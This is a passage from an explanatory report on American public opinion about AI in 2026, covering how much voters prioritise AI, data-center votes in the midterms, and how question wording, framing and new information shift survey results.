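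Many of the 27% may have given non-attitudes, since saying that extinction is likely takes as little effort as saying that an issue is important. But some may mean it and see nothing Congress could do, or expect the danger to come long after their next rent payment. Jain favors this second kind of explanation, arguing that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters see no effect on their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. That fits the explanation, although manufacturing workers were losing jobs to machines long before AI.

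A survey question about people's top two issues gives the same result for someone who ranks AI third and someone who ranks it last, so the answers don't establish that people don't care about AI.

### What people call important

AI scores much higher when people rate the importance of issues. In a poll of 1,119 adults conducted by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (AP-NORC) on October 8–12, 2026, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That compares with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war with Iran. The average respondent endorsed more than three of these five issues, since the percentages add up to 337%.

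Voters rated issues just as highly in Pew's polling from about the same time. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that majorities of registered voters called each of six issues very important to their vote, from the economy (84%) to foreign policy (57%). For education, 62% said this, although only 1% of Navigator's voters had made it their first choice.

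The table compares four issues across the three kinds of question.

| Issue | Open question (Daniller and colleagues, July) | First choice from a list (Navigator Research, May) | Among the most important issues (AP-NORC, October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 29% | 23% (cost of living 16%, jobs and the economy 7%) | 85% |
| Healthcare | 5% | 4% | 69% |
| War with Iran | 4% (all foreign policy) | 2% | 64% |
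| AI | Under 4% | 1% | 35% |

The three polls surveyed different groups in different months, so small gaps between columns are not meaningful, and concern about the war may really have grown between May and October. But every issue scores far higher when people don't have to choose among them. The order of the issues hardly changes, and AI is last in every column. The polls therefore support the claim that AI ranks low better than they support any particular percentage.

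Polls produce the highest figures when they ask about a single aspect of AI without mentioning other issues. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in September 2026, 91% considered AI guardrails important. Few people are likely to call guardrails unimportant, since the word suggests a sensible precaution. Quinnipiac's companion question is more informative because it mentioned a tradeoff, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But slower development is an abstract drawback, and few respondents would expect it to affect them personally.

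Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the issue. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found that Democrats in Gallup's pre-election survey rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Democrats were the party out of power, and Kiley and colleagues found them 17 points more likely to be extremely motivated to vote. Someone who is angry about the state of the country may rate every issue as very important, including AI. A pollster could reduce this problem by comparing each person's rating of AI with their average rating of other issues.

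### The midterm elections of November 2026

The congressional elections on November 3, 2026 tested these measures against behavior, and commentators drew opposite conclusions. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that most voters had told exit pollsters that data centers were a top issue. A week later the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal had surveyed voters after the election, said that AI ranked last among the options, "at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

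Both results can be right. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves at most around 3 in 10 for everything else. A majority can only have called data centers a top issue if the exit pollsters let people name several, so that figure reflects how people rated the issue on its own. Buchanan's 1% came from a question that made people choose between AI and other issues. Before the election, Gallup found that 30% of registered voters rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

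Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of them. These votes had consequences, so they carry more weight than poll answers and are good evidence of which side people take. But they are weak evidence of how much people care, because voters judged each measure by itself, as they would in a rating, without having to trade it off against grocery prices, and most would have been at the polling place anyway. The measures also do not represent the country, since they came up where somebody thought the matter was worth a vote, presumably because of a local dispute.

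National polls agree that most voters oppose building data centers in their communities. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported big majorities against it. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of registered voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centers in the area, and only 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them. The margin was much wider among Democratic voters.

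It is harder to establish whether such views changed who won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on hard-line positions against data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races and wrote that pro-AI super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections independently of the candidates, struggled to turn their money into victories. But Democrats did well in general that year. A month before the election, Trump's approval was 30%, and 44% of voters told Pew that they considered their vote a vote against him. Democrats with no position on data centers might have won the same races. To separate the two influences, researchers would need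 to compare otherwise similar Democrats who did and did not campaign on the issue.

Opposition to data centers is also an imperfect measure of concern about AI. A homeowner can object to the noise, the power lines and the electricity bill while using a chatbot every day, and would object to a warehouse for much the same reasons. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event where Buchanan spoke that voters felt the world was moving too fast and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any specific thing happening with AI. Votes based on that general feeling give developers little guidance on how a chatbot should answer a medical question.

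### Weak concern or strong rivals

AI could rank low because people care little about it, or because they care but have bigger worries. Tyson takes the second view. He told reporters that there is only so much "oxygen" for the top issues, and that Americans were living through a very active moment.

Cygnal's results support him. AI came last when voters chose among all the issues behind their vote. But when they chose which industries Democrats should crack down on, a question without inflation or the state of democracy as options, AI companies and data centers were among the leading targets, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Navigator's 2% for the war with Iran is further evidence, since few people would conclude from it that Americans were indifferent to a war their country was fighting.

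Competition from other issues cannot fully explain AI's low ranking, because AI also trails when people may choose as many issues as they like. In the AP-NORC poll, 65% did not choose AI even though they could choose it alongside the economy. Roughly, competition accounts for most of the gap between AI's 1% on lists and its 35% in the AP-NORC poll, and weaker concern accounts for the gap between that 35% and the economy's 85%. Most Americans seem to have been moderately worried about AI that year and more worried about several other issues.

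The issues that compete with AI for public concern differ by country. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their nation's biggest problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reported that the economy led worldwide, named by 23% of people in the median country. Americans put politics first, which was true in only eight other countries. AI could therefore move up or down the American rankings because politics became calmer or angrier, even if no one changed their mind about AI.

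AI's low rank among issues may not last. Jain compares AI with abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had protected abortion rights nationally. Earlier polls showed that ending *Roe* was unpopular but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI, too, will become a leading issue only through a crisis.

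Abortion has since fallen back down the list. Only 1% of Navigator's voters made it their first choice in May 2026, the same share as AI, though few people think Americans have stopped holding firm views on abortion. An issue can therefore have low salience even when attitudes toward it are settled. Attitudes toward AI may be less settled. When Daniller and colleagues asked adults which party they agreed with on twelve policies, 24% said neither on abortion and 51% said neither on AI, by far the highest figure of the twelve. Some of that 51% may have studied both parties' positions and rejected them, but probably more of them didn't know what the positions were.

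How important a person says an issue is to them may be a better guide to how firm their opinions are than the issue's place in a national ranking, because people who rated an issue as more important tended to give steadier answers in Schuman and Presser's research. Converse used a stricter test, counting people as part of an issue public only if they brought the issue up unprompted. As many as a third of Americans might hold fairly firm views on AI by the first standard, and perhaps one in a hundred by the second.

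## How answers change when the question changes

Pollsters can make AI look like a minor or a major concern by choosing between an open question and a rating. The choice of question also affects what people appear to think of AI. In 2026, the share of Americans with a positive view of it ranged from 9% to 42% across five well-run surveys. Part of that range comes from wording, and the rest from pollsters asking about different things. A split-ballot experiment can distinguish the two, but most of the available evidence comes from separate polls.

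### Five polls compared

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that each asked a general question about AI. All five used probability samples of US adults, which limits differences in who answered. Three offered a middle answer: Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The other two offered only positive and negative answers: Quinnipiac University's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an October Ipsos poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

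| Pollster | What people judged | Positive | Middle answer | Negative | Positive share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited or more concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% | 15% |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 9% | 52% | 39% | 19% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." will be positive or negative over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% | 32% |
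| Quinnipiac University | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in their "day-to-day life" | 34% | None | 55% | 38% |
| Ipsos, in ABC News | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 42% | None | 57% | 42% |

All five pollsters found more negative answers than positive ones, but the ratio varied widely. Pew found nearly six concerned people for every excited one, while Ipsos found about four people who called AI bad for every three who called it good.

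The last column leaves out everyone who chose the middle answer or gave no opinion, but its figures still range from 15% to 42%. They would be roughly equal if those people leaned the same way as everyone else and the questions measured the same thing. Either people who choose the middle answer lean positive, or the questions measure different things.

Gallup and Quinnipiac are the best pair for testing the first explanation because both asked about harm and good, only about two months apart. If the middle answer was the only difference that mattered, offering it would have taken 25 points from "more good" (34% down to 9%), 16 points from "more harm" (55% down to 39%) and all 11 points from people with no opinion, which adds up to the 52% who chose the middle answer in Gallup's poll. About three-quarters of the optimists would have moved to the middle, but fewer than a third of the pessimists.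 On this reading, optimism about AI is common but weak. The Ipsos results are consistent with this, since 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society and only 2% called it extremely good.

In another pair of polls, by contrast, the middle answer seems to have drawn almost entirely on the pessimists. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 34% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh the costs and 57% thought the opposite. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) asked whether people agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, and let them answer "neither agree nor disagree". The positive share was almost the same at 35%, but the negative share was only 37%, and 27% chose the middle answer. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which may have raised Verasight's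 positive share.

So a pollster can't safely guess how people who chose a middle option would divide if they had to pick a side, and readers need to know how many chose it. In a British example from Dreksler and colleagues' review, the Office for National Statistics found that 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks. Reporting only those two figures would suggest that the country was pessimistic by two to one, but the largest group, 43%, considered risks and benefits equal.

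### Different questions, not just different words

Roser's five questions differ in subject as well as wording. Pew asked about feelings, Quinnipiac asked what people expected to happen to them, and Annenberg asked about the country over ten years. Quinnipiac polled by telephone, while the other pollsters mostly used web surveys. The fieldwork ran from March to October. Any of these differences could have changed the answers.

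Quinnipiac's March poll asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of Americans were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. Pew instead asks people to weigh one feeling against the other. Someone who is somewhat excited and very concerned counts toward Quinnipiac's 35%, but would probably be part of the concerned majority in Pew's survey. A newspaper could therefore report that one in three Americans is excited about AI, or only one in eleven, depending on which poll it used.

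Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or individuals. ABC News reports that 57% of respondents in the Ipsos poll considered AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) describes a similar gap in a Fox News poll, where half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American.

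The same people answered both questions in each of these surveys, so differences between samples cannot explain the gaps. But the gaps aren't evidence of unstable opinion either, because a person can consistently answer one question positively and the other negatively. An accountant, for example, may find AI useful at work and still expect it to damage the country.

The contrast between self and society doesn't explain why 55% of people expected more harm when Quinnipiac asked about their own daily lives. Quinnipiac asked about the future, while the Fox News poll asked whether AI is a good thing, so people may like what AI does for them now but fear what it will do later. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the tense of the question.

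The title of Roser's article is also too strong, because some wordings remove the negative balance. In December 2025, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% of voters said good while 40% said bad. Naming a familiar product probably kept many of them from picturing something more threatening. But the wording wasn't the only influence, because voters had answered the same question much more favorably five months earlier (48% to 28%).

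When pollsters name a particular use of AI, the balance of opinion can vary much more. Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life, some in the spring of 2026 and the rest in the summer. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one, a balance (positive minus negative) of +41 points. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one, a balance of −63. When a question is about AI in general, each person decides which of these areas to think about, so some of the variation between general questions may come from small cues that bring different areas to mind.

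### A pause in AI development, asked three ways

In late March 2023, an open letter called on AI developers to pause some large projects for at least six months. A few days later, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about such a pause, and 69% supported it. Before answering, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Readers objected that respondents had heard only from the supporters.

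YouGov responded with a split-ballot experiment. One group read only a plain question about whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. A second group read the original question, which described the letter and its endorsement by 1,000 technology leaders. A third read about the letter and the case against it. Support was 58% with the plain question, 61% with the supporters' case and 60% with both cases. The three-point difference between the first two groups could easily be chance, because even with 1,000 people in each group, two identical questions could produce results four points apart.

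The original question got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, with the same wording. The eight-point drop must have come from something else, such as the sample, the preceding questions or events between the polls. Someone who compared only the first poll with the plain question would have found an 11-point gap and probably attributed all of it to the wording.

All three versions YouGov tested described the pause as lasting six months and covering only some kinds of AI development, both of which make it sound moderate. A version that proposed an open-ended halt, or mentioned a drawback such as delays to new medicines, might have changed support more. Another group of researchers soon asked a similar question, telling people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. They estimated support at 51%, compared with 60% for YouGov's two-sided version.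 The wording may explain some of that gap, but the two groups also drew and adjusted their samples differently.

The answer options probably matter more than the introduction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Many of the 47% might have supported a halt if it had been the only proposal, as the pause was in 2023. A campaigner for a halt could truthfully report either 30% support for stopping or 77% support for at least slowing down.

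A few days later, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% considered the pace too fast. Oddly, a larger share in the Quinnipiac poll had wanted companies to slow down. Some of them may have chosen slowing down as a compromise, since a harsher option was listed next to it.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of question format on opinions about AI came from a survey about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* described a 2022 tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. They came largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament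 with the institute.

The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked members of the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It first showed them examples of known odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

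The first estimate fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000, and the AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the AI medians imply that, in a world of 8 billion people, the expected deaths from AI-caused extinction would be 160 million on the percentage version and about 270 on the odds version.

The institute switched to odds and added examples at the same time, so the result cannot show which change mattered. People may give smaller numbers when answering in odds because they mostly see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents. The examples may have had the same effect by giving people very small probabilities to compare with. A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without examples. If the examples were responsible, graduates who had just read that lightning kills 0.0003% of people would give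 tiny percentages too.

Neither set of numbers is strong evidence of what the graduates really believed. People tend to give percentages as whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. The odds version also influenced answers, as both medians were fairly close to the example about becoming president. The relative size of the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage version and 50% in the odds version. People may have had a rough sense that AI accounted for a good part of the danger without having any idea how large the danger was.

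AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the group's surveys of AI researchers, gives two reasons not to dismiss percentages. The first is that the group knows of only one time researchers have observed the effect. The second is that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, so the effect cannot easily explain a median of 5%. This is a good reply for people who have a number in mind, but it works less well for people who have none and may type 5% just to mean "unlikely but possible".

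The same uncertainty affects polls that never mention a number. In its September poll, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Roser infers that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is probably true, but the answers reveal little about how big they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could well be somewhat concerned, and so could someone who puts it at 1 in 30 million, because extinction would be terrible. The words "could potentially" also make it easy to agree.

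Two weeks later, the Ipsos poll asked people to rate several risks from the growth of AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The two polls do not conflict, because a person can be concerned without rating the risk as high. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) had asked how concerned people were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The difference between 46% and 73% may reflect growing alarm, but it may also reflect the wording, since threatening human survival is a weaker claim than ending the human race. Nobody has asked random groups the two versions at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the 27-point difference the wording explains.

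### Whether experts are steadier

If wording mainly affects people who have not thought about a question, it should affect experts less. AI Impacts tested this in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by giving random groups different versions of its question about risk. Each group estimated the chance that humans would die out or suffer a comparably severe and lasting loss of power. One version gave the cause as future AI advances, another as humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third as future AI advances within the next 100 years. The median was 10% for one version and 5% for the other two.

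The 10% apparently came from the question about losing control. That is illogical, because losing control is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, and it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Naming a specific route may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference also looks bigger than it is, because people favor round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a few answers near the middle can move the median from one to the other.

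AI Impacts concludes that the researchers' estimate of at least 5% is robust. The estimate did hold when the description of the danger changed, but every version of the question asked for a probability directly, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect like the one among the college graduates. AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, and uses this to show that worried specialists did not inflate the result. But this finding also means that researchers who have hardly considered the subject give the same number as those who have, which is a reason not to treat the number as the product of careful thought.

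On other subjects, the researchers' forecasts were less consistent. AI Impacts reports that they often changed with how a question was framed, including on questions about when AI would reach a given ability. Pollsters can ask about timing by naming a year and asking how likely the event is by then, or by naming a probability and asking in which year it will be reached.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. Their study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), used both formats, but each person answered in only one.

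| Group | Median chance by 2034 | Median chance by 2100 | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% | 70% | 2050 | 2100 |
| US public | 30% | 60% | 2050 | 2075 |

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two formats in when people thought the event would become more likely than not. The raw answers differed more between formats. Members of the public given fixed dates put the chance at 60% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities expected it to reach 90% by 2075.

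The format probably caused this, because respondents had to name a year and could not answer "never". Elsewhere in the survey, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%. At least half the public sample therefore gave AI at most a 75% chance of ever having it, so for them the chance would not reach 90% in any year. The researchers' median for "never" was 10%, so many of them faced the same problem despite their expertise.

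Experts' opinions can resist persuasion even when they vary with the format of the question. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither group changed the other's views much. The median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

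### Jobs, regulation and sponsored polls

Polls about AI and jobs give much more consistent results than polls about AI in general, even when a group with a stake in the issue chose the wording. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group critical of large technology companies commissioned in December 2025, asked 1,800 registered voters to agree or disagree with statements about the harm AI would do. The table compares its item on jobs with questions from three organizations without a comparable stake, including a May poll by CBS News (2026).

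| Sponsor | Wording | Expect fewer jobs | Reject this or expect more jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group | Agree or disagree that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities" | 69% | 19% disagree |
| Pew Research Center, a research organization | Whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over 20 years | 71% | 5% expect more |
| Quinnipiac University, a university | Whether advances in AI will increase or decrease job opportunities or make little difference | 70% | 7% expect more |
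| CBS News, a news organization | Whether AI will "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on the number of jobs" | 65% | 18% expect more |

One-sided statements usually attract some extra agreement, but the advocacy group's 69% falls within the range of results from neutral questions. The wording may still have had some effect. Quinnipiac found 56% expecting fewer job opportunities in April 2025 and 70% in March 2026, so a neutral question in December might have come out somewhat below 69%. But the wording is very unlikely to have created the majority, since Gallup, which asked about the next ten years, found an even larger one of 79%.

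The polls differed more on the share expecting more jobs, which was 5% in Pew's survey and 18% in the CBS poll. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 14% did. The CBS results show no "not sure" group, so people without a view may have chosen among the three answers. Still, most people in both polls expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Opinions on the amount of regulation are nearly as steady. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 13% thought it was doing enough. Annenberg's spring survey, which overlapped with Quinnipiac's by a day or two, also offered "about the right amount" and "too much" as answers, and 65% said "too little." The added choices lowered the share who wanted more regulation by nine points at most.

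Large majorities hold up better when the wording changes, partly because it takes a bigger shift to reverse them. Suppose that people's support for a proposal follows a bell curve, and that the wording determines how much support someone needs to feel before saying yes. If a new wording moves that threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ), a result of 50% changes by about 10 points and a result of 80% by 6 to 8 points. Reversing an 80% majority would take a shift of 0.84 standard deviations, but reversing a 57% majority would take only 0.18. A change of wording is therefore much less likely to reverse Gallup's finding that 79% say AI will reduce jobs than Ipsos's finding that 57% say AI is bad for society.

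People can be clear about what they want from government without having a view on how it should be done. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should "take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence". Respondents favored the federal government over the states by 52% to 15%, but 33% were not sure. Only 1% were not sure whether the government had done too little. The survey may have offered "not sure" more visibly on one question than on the other, but that probably wouldn't explain all of the 32-point gap.

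Such a question is easy to exploit in the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. A company that wants one set of national rules could cite the 52% as support for overriding state laws. But a voter can want the federal government to lead and still want her own state's law to stay in force until it does. An opponent could ask whether states should be free to protect children if Congress fails to act, and would probably also get a majority. Many of the same people could be in both majorities, because neither question requires a choice between a weak national law and a strong state one.

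## How answers change with framing and new information

Researchers can also keep the question the same and randomly assign people to read different material before answering, such as a news article or a politician's statement. A control group usually reads nothing. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a large difference between their answers most likely comes from the material.

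A difference in answers after a change in framing or new information does not prove that people's opinions are unstable. Suppose a man supports letting police officers use AI to write their reports, and then reads that the software sometimes adds details nobody witnessed. If this is news to him and he changes his mind, he is responding sensibly to new information. If he already knew it and the article only reminded him of it, his changed answer shows a framing effect, and he may well give his old answer again next week.

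Most experiments mix framing with new information, because a text that stresses a risk usually also contains facts that some readers did not know. Researchers can partly separate the two by keeping the facts constant and changing only the language. They can also ask again weeks later, since people should retain a fact they learned for longer than a thought that was on their minds when they first answered.

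### The same facts in different words

Critics of AI companies often object that human-like language, such as writing that a model "thinks", will give people an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. They edited published articles about large language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests products or videos) into two versions with the same content. Readers of one version learned that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

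In this part of the study, 718 people answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can distinguish evidence of no effect from a failure to find one. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

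In the study by Hou and colleagues, people read several pages of unfamiliar material, and its style made no clear difference to what they thought afterward. This is some evidence against the view that opinions about AI shift with every choice of words. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that human-like language might still matter to someone who reads it every day for years.

Very short messages don't seem to change attitudes much either. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed some people one sentence about AI's promise and others one sentence about its dangers, including the end of humanity. In Palm and colleagues' summary of the results, 58% of people who saw neither sentence supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who saw the hopeful sentence and 55% of those who saw the alarming one.

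### Beliefs move further than views on regulation

Longer texts with more content have larger effects. The 1,330 people who got only a short definition of AI were the control group in Palm and colleagues' May 2024 experiment. Another 829 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and 877 read a similarly long article on the risks in the same areas. Everyone then rated AI's likely effects on these areas and on quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). Compared with the control group, the average rating was 0.40 points higher among people who read the positive article and 0.80 points lower among those who read the negative one.

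Views on regulation changed much less. The negative article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, also on a seven-point scale, and the positive article had no detectable effect. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points after the negative article and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. (Palm and colleagues report exactly the same two figures for whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

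Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. They gave 2,142 Americans a positive text about how AI can save energy, especially in buildings, a negative text about how much electricity AI consumes, or no text. Respondents answered on scales from −100 to 100. Those who read no text averaged 8.5 on whether AI would help or harm the environment. The positive text raised this average by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, a gap of about 50 points between the two groups. The same two groups were less than 10 points apart on stricter environmental regulation of AI companies.

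The table gives each change as a percentage of the full length of the scale, so that the two studies can be compared.

| Study and text | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues, negative article | −13.3% | +3.5% |
| Palm and colleagues, positive article | +6.7% | None detected |
| Brodeur and colleagues, negative text | −14.7% | +2.7% |
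| Brodeur and colleagues, positive text | +10.3% | −2.1% (could be chance) |

The texts may have changed policy views less than beliefs because the policy questions matched the texts less closely, not because policy views are firmer. Someone who has just read that AI uses as much electricity as a whole country hardly needs an opinion of her own to say that AI harms the environment. To decide on regulation, she also has to consider whether the government would do it well and what it would cost. Brodeur and colleagues found a large effect when a policy matched the text closely. The positive text raised support for subsidizing AI-run heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, more than three times its effect on regulation.

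Some of these changes look like learning. After reading any of the texts, people rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment about 4 to 5 points lower on a 0–100 scale, apparently because they had read something they had not considered and realized they knew less than they thought. Other results look more like a change of mood. The negative text also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general by 10.5 points, although electricity use is a small part of that question.

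Brodeur and colleagues attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, and found a difference between the two on only one of many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

### A politician's statement in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on political messages about AI, run in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The 11,418 participants received either no statement or one of three invented statements by a politician on AI and automation. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced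 one called the future uncertain, combined the possible effects from the other two, and promised both kinds of policy.

Before reading anything, most people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (66% in the control group), but few knew much about it. Given three possible answers, only 24% correctly chose prediction as the way large language models work, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Many of the rest presumably shared a wrong idea, such as that the software follows fixed rules or copies the human brain.

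In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The table shows how far each statement changed this figure and the reasons people gave for their answers.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Give pro-market reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | Not reported here |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | +2.9 points |
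| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | +8.3 points |

The statements affected people's reasons more than their conclusions. After the optimistic statement, many more people mentioned the advantages of free markets, but few of them stopped wanting intervention. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which new considerations change an answer only if they change which side the considerations favor overall.

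All three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Even a politician's praise of AI seems to have made people think that the government should do something about it. Support for taxing robots, however, was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

People's views shifted most when a statement contradicted what they already thought. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who started out pessimistic, and the other two mostly raised concern about jobs among those who started out optimistic. Pessimists had probably already heard the arguments in a pessimistic statement. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in how easily the statements swayed people who knew more about AI and people who knew less.

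Changing what people say they want is easier than getting them to act. About 43% of the full sample said they would sign a petition on AI, but only around 3% then signed one online. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about three points.

The experiments by Palm and by Battiston share a weakness, because people who were given something to read had to pass a check that the control group did not. Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. Battiston and colleagues let people continue only once they had correctly answered questions about the statement they read. In both studies, the control group ended up larger than any of the reading groups (3,304 people against 2,650 to 2,773 in Battiston's). The researchers may have planned larger control groups. But if the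 groups started out equal, the reading groups lost impatient people whom the control group kept, and this may explain part of the difference in answers.

### Warnings about human extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that reading about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some critics argue that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from these present harms. If people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, a vivid warning might well make them think less about the present harms. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

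That is good evidence that the subject doesn't distract individual readers. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it may still distract institutions, which have limited money and staff. A government office that hires five people to work on extinction may not hire five to work on bias, even if its employees worry about both.

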